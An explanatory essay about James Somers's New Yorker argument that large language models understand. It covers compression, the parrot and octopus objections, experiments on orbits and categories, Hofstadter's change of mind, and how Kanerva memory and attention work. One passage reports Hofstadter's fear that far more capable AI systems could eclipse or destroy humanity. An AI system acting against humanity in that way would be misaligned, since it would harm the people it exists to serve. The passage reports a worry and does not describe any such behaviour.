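# James Somers's New Yorker essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking"

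## What Somers argued and how it departed from earlier New Yorker essays

"The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", an essay by the writer and programmer James Somers, appeared in The New Yorker's issue of 10 November 2025 under the print headline "Open Mind". It was online by 4 November, when the blogger Manton Reece (2025) recommended it. Somers argues that ChatGPT and similar systems understand much of what they write about, though he does not think they have an inner life. This account of the essay relies on published commentary, chiefly the computer scientist Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI* and the education writer Med Kharbach's *Does AI Think and Understand?*.

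The systems at issue are large language models, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a program built from many small units arranged in layers. The idea goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the 1940s. Their framework laid the groundwork for many of today's networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Each unit holds a number, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights. The network produces an output from an example, and a procedure called backpropagation works back from the error, layer by layer, to find how much each connection contributed to it. Training then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

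A large language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. To write a reply, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Companies also train their models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Inside the network, a word becomes a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space of many dimensions. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and directions in the space can also carry meaning. Somers explained this in a 2017 article for MIT Technology Review, *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a result near "Rome", although nobody programmed in anything about capitals.

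### Three senses of "thinking"

"Thinking" can mean having experiences, reasoning through a problem step by step, or understanding. Someone who hears that a machine thinks may well suppose that it has experiences. Newport reports that Somers blames much of the confusion about AI on this habit of picturing thought as a "Joycean inner monologue". Somers regards understanding, which he describes as "having a grasp of what's going on", as an underappreciated kind of thinking.

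Somers claims only that AI understands. In the passage Newport quotes, he denies that ChatGPT has an inner life but says it seems to know what it is talking about. Kharbach goes further than Somers and argues that AI also reasons.

Much of the writing against thinking machines therefore does not address Somers's argument. In June 2026 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The Atlantic that no AI is conscious. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes his reasoning. A model asked to continue a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write the dialogue, but nobody supposes that this creates two conscious men. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as the model's Caesar. Somers could accept every step of this. Writing a convincing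 Caesar takes some knowledge of Caesar, and whatever does the writing has that knowledge, whether or not the character is conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. That would weaken Somers's argument only if understanding required consciousness, which Masley (2026) disputes in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that human understanding mostly depends on neither, and that where it does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

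### The sprinkler

Kharbach retells Somers's test case, which involved a broken children's sprinkler at a playground. Somers's friend Max knew the fix was somewhere among a confusing set of old pipes and valves, so he photographed the pipes and asked ChatGPT-4o for help. The model identified a backflow preventer, a device that stops irrigation water from running back into the supply, and pointed out a yellow valve that probably controlled the flow. Max turned it, and the water came on.

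On Somers's account, understanding the problem would require the model to have some grasp of which way the water ran, what each valve did to it and why turning one of them would help. A model with that grasp would give the answer Max got, but so would a model that matched the photograph well to a stock of plumbing advice. One success cannot show which explanation is right, especially when people retell the story because the model succeeded.

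Follow-up questions could be a better test. Max might have asked what would happen if he closed a different valve, sent a picture of the same pipes with the handles repainted and one section disconnected, or added an irrelevant detail to see whether the advice changed. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the fruit makes no difference, so the answer is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with these details than on the originals. They reported this in 2025 about models that are now old, so the scores are little guide to current systems. The method is still good, because anyone who understands counting will ignore the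 size of the kiwis.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses how to build better measures of machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She also denies that AI thinks or reasons as humans do. Somers can accept that, since a system might understand how a valve works through a process unlike human thought.

The linguist Emily Bender would object at an earlier point. In 2021 she and three colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave this line of criticism its name. They argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that the reader supplies the meaning. On this view, Max knew what a valve was and what he wanted from it when he was at the playground, and he read an instruction into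 a probable string of words.

Bender had already made a related point with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of the castaways. It handles small talk well. But when the other castaway meets a bear, has only some sticks, and asks what to do, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

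Stephen Downes, who writes on education and technology, compares the octopus to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. Downes complains that such arguments beg the question. He argues that if human cognition also takes place in a neural network, then it too is a matter of probabilities, and the head has no separate place for meanings. A simpler objection is that the playground scene nearly repeats the bear scene, with a person facing a physical problem and asking for instructions, except that this time the instructions work. Bender could fairly reply that ChatGPT-4o takes in pictures, whereas the octopus had only the cable, but then the octopus argument would apply to text-only systems and not to the one Max used.

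"Stochastic parrot" conflates a claim about mechanism with a claim about meaning. The first is that a model only tracks which words tend to follow which. Evidence can count against this, and The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* objects that talk of word guessing misdescribes how the models work. The second is that words have meaning only for beings who use them to refer to things and to tell each other things. No improvement in a model's answers would refute this claim, so a sceptic who holds it need not concede anything when the sprinkler comes on.

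### The argument in steps

Somers takes his account of understanding partly from Eric Baum's 2003 book *What Is Thought?* With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. To understand something is to have a compressed model of it and to use that model to predict. (Compression means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities.)
2. Training a large network on next-token prediction produces a compressed model of the things the text is about.
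3. Large language models are networks with that training, and they use what they learned when they answer.
4. So large language models have some understanding.

Newport presents Baum's idea as a definition of thinking, and Kharbach presents it as a definition of understanding. The difference matters little, since Somers treats understanding as a kind of thinking. How strongly one reads the first premise matters more. Newport describes Somers as noting that next-token prediction *resembles* Baum's definition, but a resemblance is not enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion requires that a compressed predictive model be sufficient for understanding, which is not obvious. A weather-forecasting program predicts fairly well with a compressed model of the atmosphere, and few people would say that it understands rain. Somers's defenders could answer that the program does only one thing,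 whereas ChatGPT can handle subjects as different as plumbing and poetry. That answer is reasonable, but it adds a requirement of breadth to the definition.

The second premise faces a different objection, that a model of text might model only text. Benjamin Riley published a version of this argument in The Verge in the same month as Somers's essay. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, he argued that human thinking is largely independent of human language, so better modelling of language gives little reason to expect intelligence. People who have lost their language can still reason, which shows that thought doesn't require words. But words could still carry traces of the thought that went into them, since most people who write about valves have thought about valves first.

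Somers also draws on researchers who study minds and brains. Kharbach names Doris Tsao, Jonathan Cohen and Douglas Hofstadter, and attributes to all three the view that the models' pattern recognition and association mirror processes in the brain, so that studying AI may teach people about themselves. Tsao is a neuroscientist known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. In Somers's 2017 article, Cohen, a computational psychologist at Princeton, described backpropagation as the basis of all deep learning. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who spent decades trying to reproduce human thought in programs. The post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records his surprise that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

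Their support matters mainly to the first premise. If brains also understand by compressing experience, as Kharbach reports Somers saying, then Baum's definition is more than a convenient standard that machines happen to meet. Somers ends with the worry that a full explanation of thinking could be, in Kharbach's paraphrase, both science's greatest triumph and its most dangerous discovery.

### The magazine before and after

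Earlier New Yorker essays had mostly taken a more skeptical view of A.I. In February 2023, Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, a lossy copy of other people's text. That April, Newport's *What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?* explained how the program works, arguing that people can't predict its consequences if they treat it as a mysterious black box. The same year, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *There Is No A.I.* that there are ways to control the technology, but that people first have to stop mythologizing it.

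Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has, which is close to the complaint in Lanier's title. Both complaints apply more to Somers's headline than to his thesis, because the thesis is about large language models, which are a definite kind of program.

Chiang returned in August 2024 to argue that art results from making a lot of choices. Simon Willison excerpts the argument in *6 posts tagged "new-yorker"*. Chiang reasons that a ten-thousand-word story needs something like ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. Even if the program understood every word, its user would still have made only about a hundred choices, so this argument and Somers's can both be right. In August 2025, Newport asked in the title of another New Yorker essay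 what would happen if A.I. did not get much better than it was.

Most of these essays were about control, art, or the pace of progress rather than understanding, and the one piece mainly about Somers's question had reached a conclusion much closer to his. The contrast with his essay therefore doesn't show that the magazine changed its mind.

That piece was Joshua Rothman's November 2023 profile of Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who did much to make neural networks work. Nieman Storyboard reprinted it with Rothman's annotations. In it, Hinton answered the jibe that language models are glorified autocomplete. He said that to be really good at predicting the next word, you have to understand what is being said, so training a system to predict well amounts to "forcing it to understand". Somers's second premise, two years later, makes the same claim.

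Hinton also described asking ChatGPT to explain the joke "Fox News is an oxy moron". It first said the joke meant that Fox was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it said the joke implied that Fox was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The hint makes this weaker evidence of understanding than Hinton's astonishment suggests, though needing a hint to get a pun does not show that a listener understood nothing.

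Rothman included the sceptics' view, noting that the networks learn from huge stores of information about a world they do not really inhabit. Yet in his annotations he says that the piece centres on whether artificial intelligence is a kind of real intelligence, and that something like autocomplete may account for most of human mental life. Rothman is also the magazine's ideas editor, so the view that language models understand had support there well before November 2025. Somers's essay was new in that a New Yorker writer made the case in his own voice, under a headline that announced it.

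Newport's reaction is another reason to doubt that the writers divide neatly into camps. He had written two of the more skeptical essays, but he praised Somers warmly, above all for reasoning from the mechanisms inside language models. Newport contrasts him with the biologist Bret Weinstein, who told Joe Rogan's podcast audience that a model learns language much as a baby does and will become conscious at some moment nobody can identify. Newport calls that approach pre-modern because it starts with a story that explains the behaviour and then draws conclusions from the story, as people once did when they attributed lightning to the gods. He agrees with Somers that a fixed network can hold an impressive amount of understanding, but insists that it does not plan.

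The method fits Somers's habits. In *The McPhee method*, Somers (2025) describes finishing all his reporting before he drafts, and says his notes for one profile of two programmers ran to 190,000 words.

The essay departs most sharply from Somers's own earlier work. His first big magazine assignment became a profile of Hofstadter for The Atlantic, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* (2013). In a passage that Longreads excerpted, Somers compared feeding machines billions of examples to doing calculus homework on a graphing calculator, which works until you need to understand calculus. In 2017 he wrote more bluntly in MIT Technology Review that neural networks were "thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers", and he wondered whether the AI revolution was ending rather than beginning. He described a program that correctly captioned a picture of doughnuts on a table but described a girl brushing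 her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat.

But in the 2017 article Somers also explained what he thought computers lacked. He wrote that a friend's two-year-old daughter, unlike a computer, would soon have a model in her mind of how the whole world works. That is close to the standard he later took from Baum. Over eight years, Somers seems to have kept his idea of what understanding requires but changed his mind about whether machines have it.

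Somers's own use of A.I. models may have influenced his argument. In November 2023 The New Yorker published his "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft", about GPT-4's effect on programming as a profession. Simon Willison, in *2 items tagged "newyorker"*, found it more nuanced than its headline and picked out a line in which Somers says that programming is less about knowledge or skill than about patience.

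The New Yorker covered the subject again in February 2026, when Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported on attempts by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, to find out what goes on inside the model. In an exchange quoted by Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, considered how it should answer someone whose dog has died. She wanted Claude to disclaim direct personal experience but still say that it understands, which is close to Somers's position. Her preference is a decision about what a product should say and isn't evidence that the product would be right. *A.I. Isn't People*, from the newsletter Today in Tabs, recommended Lewis-Kraus's article and then used it as a case study of common mistakes in thinking and writing about AI.

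Rivka Galchen's "The Year Math Changed Forever," published on 1 November 2026, describes how mathematicians were coping with AI solving problems that had stumped them for decades. Those solutions answered the question Newport had asked in August 2025. They also made the parrot objection much harder to maintain, at least as a claim about how AI works, because a system that only recombined what people had already written would have had no such proofs to repeat.

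## Understanding as compression

Somers's first premise draws on the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues in *What Is Thought?* (2003) that the mind is a compact program whose structure corresponds to the structure of the world. Baum thinks people learn quickly because evolution did much of the search for this program, so they start out ready to consider only the possibilities that make sense. Newport points out that Jeff Hawkins made a similar argument a year later in *On Intelligence*.

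Compactness matters because a compact description can apply to new cases. Suppose someone records where a ball lands after each of a thousand throws. The record is long and helps little with predicting a throw at a new angle. A formula for the ball's path fits on one line and covers the new throw too. A short formula is also unlikely to fit a thousand landings by luck, so if it fits them all, it has probably captured something real about how balls move. Baum thinks understanding works the same way on a much larger scale.

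### Prediction and file size

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In Claude Shannon's information theory, a token with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 needs 4, because 1 must be halved four times to reach 1/16.

Suppose each word in the sentence "Max turned the yellow valve" is one token, and the file already contains "Max". A weak predictor treats sixteen words as equally likely at every step, while a better one has learned something about English and plumbing.

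| Next word | Weak predictor | Cost | Better predictor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turned | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| the | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| yellow | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| valve | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 16 bits | | 9 bits |

The better predictor uses seven fewer bits, though it saves none on "yellow", which the earlier words don't help predict. Misplaced confidence would have added bits. For example, if the predictor had given "valve" a probability of 1/1,024, that word alone would have taken 10 bits.

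Arithmetic coding can compress a real file to almost exactly this length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual word's part, divides that part in the same way for the following word, and so on. After the four words above, the better predictor's interval is 1/512 wide, and a binary number of about nine digits can identify it. The decoder runs the same model, finds which part contains the number at each step, and recovers the sentence exactly. Next-token training reduces the average number of bits needed per token, so it is training in compression even if nobody saves a file.

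Turning a compressor back into a predictor is harder. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that it works if the compressor preserves order, meaning that texts earlier in dictionary order get codes earlier in dictionary order. All the texts that begin with the same words then share one unbroken run of codes, and the size of the run gives the probability of those words. Without that property, the conversion can fail completely, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which modern cryptography relies). For example, a file might contain a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor can discard the string and keep the key, but a predictor reading from left to right has to guess the string before it reaches the key, and does no better than chance. Baum's definition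 therefore needs both compactness and prediction. This problem doesn't arise for language models, because they compress text by predicting it.

### How well the models compress

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured the effect with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained mainly on text. They used it to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The text shrank to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program. In their table of results, the images shrank to 48.0%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Their abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the ranking is the same. Random data did not shrink, because it has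 no regularities to exploit.

These rates leave out the size of the model. Anyone who wants to decompress the file also needs Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Including it makes the compressed version of one gigabyte about 140 times the size of the original, but the same weights can be reused for any amount of further text, so they add less per gigabyte as the amount grows. Delétang and colleagues also trained some very small models on Wikipedia. One with 3.2 million parameters reduced the text to 17.7% of its original size, including the model itself, which was well ahead of gzip, but it more than doubled the size of the images. They mention that one could instead count the size of the training program rather than the finished weights, because the receiver could repeat the training. That is closer to Baum's picture, in which a small genome gives rise to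 a much larger brain.

Later work mostly supports the link between compression and ability. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that compressors built on language models use 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text, compared with 2.58 for gzip. *Information Capacity* (2025) proposes rating models by how well they compress text relative to the computing they use. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports a strong linear relationship between compression and performance in knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics, and calls it a prevailing view that compression can give rise to intelligence. The relationship is weaker evidence for that view than it seems, because larger models could simply be better at both.

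### The blurry JPEG

Ted Chiang agrees that language models compress, and he thinks this counts against them. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), he compares ChatGPT to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The model retains much of the information on the web, but anyone looking for an exact sequence gets an approximation. Because the approximation is grammatical, readers do not notice that it is inexact. Chiang illustrates the danger with a Xerox photocopier whose lossy compression produced numbers that were readable but wrong. He attributes hallucinations, the false answers that models give to factual questions, to the same kind of compression.

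Chiang means a different kind of compression from the one Delétang and colleagues measured. They used a trained model to compress new text so that it could be recovered exactly, while he describes the model itself as a lossy copy of the text it learned from.

Chiang concedes that the best way to compress some material is to understand it. Someone with a file of a million sums could save some space by looking for repeated digits, but they would save the most by working out the rules of arithmetic and writing a calculator program. The program would regenerate every answer in the file and also handle sums that were never in it. Chiang doubted that the models of the time understood even arithmetic, because they often went wrong on large numbers.

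Like Chiang, Somers thinks that the models compress. Kharbach quotes him as writing that they "compress experience just like real neural networks do", and Somers counts this in favour of their understanding. He and Chiang disagree about what next-token training keeps. The JPEG is a good comparison if training keeps an approximate record of what people wrote, but the calculator from Chiang's essay is a better one if training keeps rules from which a model can work out what people would write.

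One objection to the JPEG comparison is that a JPEG is a copy of a single picture. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computational complexity blog, suggests thinking of everything people have written as a random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes the water from orange juice, and generating text adds randomness back. This fits what the models do, since users mostly want text that nobody has written yet. But the analogy doesn't show that the models kept the right things, which has to be tested by experiment.

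### Categories that are too tidy

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined what models keep of ordinary concepts. In the 1970s psychologists had people rate how typical various items were of their categories. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues gathered these ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories and compared them with the vectors for the same words in more than 40 models. Clusters of the vectors matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Within a category, however, the closeness of a word's vector to the category's vector had little to do with how typical people rated the item. For most models the correlation was below 0.2.

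Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the items for efficiency, penalizing groupings that divided the items finely or put dissimilar items together. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories every time. They conclude that models compress more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result, while people keep categories that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly. If they are right, compressing information more efficiently can make understanding worse.

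However, the scoring probably put the human categories at a disadvantage, because the clustering method picks groups whose vectors lie close together, and closeness counts for half of the efficiency score. The study also examined the models' vectors, not their answers. A model with an oddly placed "robin" vector might still answer correctly if asked which of two birds is more typical. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5 because outsiders cannot access their vectors.

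Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured compression differently and got a result that fits Somers's argument better. (Jonathan Cohen, one of the scientists Somers draws on, is a co-author.) They estimated how much information a model's internal activity contains about the text it has read and about the text that follows. A well-compressed model retains little about the earlier text except what helps predict what follows. Across 47 models, benchmark scores were unrelated to the amount of information about the following text, but they correlated at 0.52 with the ratio of that information to information about the earlier text. Shani and colleagues, by contrast, had found no correlation between their efficiency score and results on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

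These findings are compatible, because tidy groups of nouns don't help much in predicting a sentence. A lossy compressor should discard the details that people don't need for their purpose. An MP3 file, for example, drops frequencies that humans can't hear, so it would be a poor recording for dogs, which can hear some of them.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits allow a sharper test, since physicists know the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them.

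Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on 1% of the correct values for the force on each planet in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the task, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and not on distance. The program did find Newton's law when it was applied to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions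 and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the size of the force at 10 of the 450 points in an orbit and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have long since surpassed all three.

Their work on the board game Othello suggests an explanation. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

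The best reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. It never learned an accurate spatial map, and without one it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors. The model's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly when it was given 100 earlier positions, and encoded the force when it was given only the last two.

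This helps Somers a good deal. Kepler surely understood something about planets, and an ellipse is a very compact description of an orbit. But the model with the ellipses also predicted better than the one with the forces, so training to predict would not by itself have led to Newton's law. That law has an advantage only when the data include more than orbits, such as tides and falling apples, which the network never had to predict. Liu and colleagues also gave the network a large hint by choosing two positions, which they knew was all Newton's equations need. A language model learns from text about apples and tides as well as planets, so it is more likely to learn general rules, though it may do so for some subjects and not others.

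### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Good compression is not sufficient for understanding. gzip reduces Wikipedia to a third of its size, mostly by spotting repeated strings, without understanding the articles. Better compression would not necessarily bring understanding either. The orbit model predicted almost perfectly, which would make it an excellent compressor of orbits, but it could not use what it had learned to work out a force. For Somers's first premise to hold, the compressed model must therefore be broad enough to help with questions outside the task that produced it.

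Understanding seems to require some compression. A system that stored every case separately could not handle a new one, and no brain or computer has room for every case it might meet. But understanding does not require the best possible compression. People understand birds well with categories that Shani and colleagues score as wasteful, and a physicist who understands gravity may be much worse than a language model at guessing the next word of a physics textbook.

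A low compression rate therefore cannot show that a model understands its subject. Somers needs evidence that training has produced something like Chiang's calculator and not just a large collection of memorized sums. Researchers can look for that evidence by giving the model problems whose answers nobody has written down, or by examining what the network does as it works out an answer.

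## Recognition, memory and the attention mechanism

A compressed model of the world is of little use unless you can tell which part of it applies. A plumber who knows what a backflow preventer does still has to recognise one among the pipes. Douglas Hofstadter, one of the scientists Somers draws on, believes thinking is almost entirely this kind of recognition.

Hofstadter, in *Presidential Lectures*, calls recognition analogy-making, by which he means matching something new to something in memory that differs from it in countless ways. His everyday example is hearing a low rumble and thinking "helicopter". No two helicopters sound quite alike, so the listener has to fit the new noise to a category built from earlier ones. His abstract example is a newspaper story about one group violently driving another out of a region. The phrase "ethnic cleansing" comes to the reader's mind, although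 it appears nowhere in the article. It would come just as readily to someone who heard the story or read it in Braille, so this recognition doesn't depend on any one sense.

In the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, Hofstadter's research group describes a continuum from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back seat of a car, to recognising a mess in a friend's romance. The group also draws no line between remembering one event and having a concept, which it regards as a hundred similar memories blurred together.

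Hofstadter's view that reasoning is far from the core of thought seems too strong. Someone checking a long proof has to keep the steps in order, however quickly they recognise each one. Hofstadter allows that his view may be too broad. Somers needs only the weaker claim that recognising what a situation is amounts to a kind of understanding.

### From Google Translate to ChatGPT

For most of his career, Hofstadter thought computers were nowhere near doing this. His group wrote programs for tiny artificial worlds, such as Copycat, which was designed to answer questions like "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" The group wanted to understand the gap between computers and minds, not to make computers smarter.

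In a January 2018 Atlantic article, Douglas Hofstadter tested Google Translate and found it wanting. One test, quoted in New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), describes a house where everything comes in pairs, with his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so "sa voiture" can mean "his car" or "her car", and a word-for-word translation gives "sa voiture et sa voiture". A person who pictures the house sees that the passage is about the contrast between his and hers, and adds a word or two to keep it. In a passage quoted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*, Hofstadter says he lets the ideas in a text call up related ideas, most of them unconscious, before he looks for words in the other language.

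The subheading of Hofstadter's essay called Google Translate "a long way from real understanding". Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) replied that Hofstadter was criticizing it for not translating as well as he did. This objection has some force against his harder tests, such as the passage of educated Chinese that Teach You Backwards' *South Study Walking* reprints. It has less force against his example about the cars, because keeping track of who owns what doesn't require literary skill.

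Hofstadter went on to criticize GPT-2 and GPT-3, though *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had been voicing worries in private since at least 2014. By 2023 he had said publicly that he had changed his mind. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview, he rejected the view that all of ChatGPT's output is inherently meaningless. His reasons go back to a program he wrote in the 1960s that strung random words together according to a grammar. He decided that its words meant nothing because nothing tied their use to the world. He thinks symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time, and he now thinks ChatGPT's symbols do this a great deal. He had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1, but he thought such nonsense was getting rarer.

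Hofstadter grants the models meaning, and he reasons that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He calls this a slippery slope and says that nobody knows where on it the current systems are. Somers does not go as far as consciousness. But both men changed their minds in the same way, by keeping an old standard and deciding that machines had started to meet it. The translation "Sa voiture et sa voiture" doesn't distinguish the cars' two owners, and a system that does is better by the test Hofstadter had in mind in the 1960s.

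Hofstadter is unhappy about this. He had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. He now fears that systems with far more knowledge and speed will soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He was torn between expecting this in five years and in twenty. He thought it possible, though not clear, that the systems would destroy us. They also made him suspect that the human mind is less complex than he had imagined, which left him feeling diminished. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes a different warning from him, that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. The two views are compatible, since a thinking system may still be wrong about a great deal.

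Somers's change of mind isn't strong evidence by itself. He gives his impression of what the models write, but no new test of it and no explanation of how they write it.

### Kanerva's memory

In the same interview, Hofstadter mentions that Pentti Kanerva wrote the text editor Hofstadter used for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In 1988 Kanerva published a model of human long-term memory, called sparse distributed memory, that performs a very simple kind of recognition. The model is relevant to Somers's claim that association in language models mirrors processes in the brain.

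Kanerva started from the idea that distances between concepts in the mind correspond to distances between points in a space of many dimensions. In *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, Kanerva (1992) describes a version in which every point is a string of 1,000 bits. A string might encode a face or a moment of experience, and it can serve both as an address for storing something and as the thing stored. There are 2^1,000 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Keeler and Denning (1986) point out in *Notes on Implementation of Sparsely Distributed Memory*. No memory could have a place for each, so Kanerva's has a million storage locations with fixed, random addresses.

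An incoming address will practically never match one of these exactly. The memory therefore uses all the locations nearby:

1. To write a pattern, the memory compares the pattern's address with the address of every location and selects the locations that differ from it in at most 447 bits. On average there are 445 of them.
2. Each location has 1,000 counters, one per bit, which start at zero. In every selected location, a 1 in the pattern raises the matching counter by one and a 0 lowers it by one. Later patterns add to the same counters.
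3. To read, the memory takes a cue, selects the locations within 447 bits of the cue, and adds up their counters bit by bit. A positive total gives a 1 and any other total gives a 0.

The cue need not be exact, because random strings are so far apart. Two random strings disagree on each bit with probability 1/2, so they differ in 500 places on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2), or about 16. If someone flips 200 bits of a stored address to make a cue, the cue is 200 bits from its target but about 500 from any unrelated address. An unrelated address would have to be 19 standard deviations closer than average to be as close as the target.

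Closeness matters because nearby addresses select many of the same locations. An exact cue selects all 445 locations that hold the target, so the target gets 445 votes on each bit. An unrelated pattern shares 0.2 locations with the cue on average. A cue with 200 wrong bits still shares about 34 locations with its target, 170 times as many.

Whether 34 votes are enough depends on how many patterns the memory holds. If it holds 1,000 random patterns, Kanerva's noise estimate implies that reading will return the target with roughly 20 wrong bits, and using that result as the cue for a second reading will correct almost all of them. If it holds 10,000, the other patterns interfere so much that the result is slightly worse than the cue.

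Kanerva's (1989) *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory* gives an example close to Hofstadter's idea of a concept. The example uses 256-bit patterns, laid out as 16-by-16 grids, that show a circle. Nine copies of the circle, each with a fifth of its bits changed at random, are stored in the memory with themselves as addresses. A tenth noisy copy then retrieves a fairly clean circle, which in turn retrieves a nearly perfect one. The memory builds this circle from the nine noisy copies, since the perfect circle was never stored.

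However, moving the circle slightly to one side could change a large share of the bits and spoil the match. Kanerva says this makes raw pixels poor features for vision. The memory can match two things only if the encoding has already given them similar bits.

### How attention works

Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "Max turned the valve because it was stuck", the model needs information about "valve" when it reaches "it". The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned grids of weights to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every token so far, then averages the tokens' values, with the best-matching tokens counting most. If training has gone well, "valve" counts for a lot. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with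 different weights, and a model stacks many layers.

In symbols, token i gets the weight wᵢ, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

wᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Here q is the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. The dot product q·kᵢ measures how well the query and key match. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function exp is the exponential, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the weights favour the best match. The denominator is a sum over all the tokens, which makes the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called softmax.

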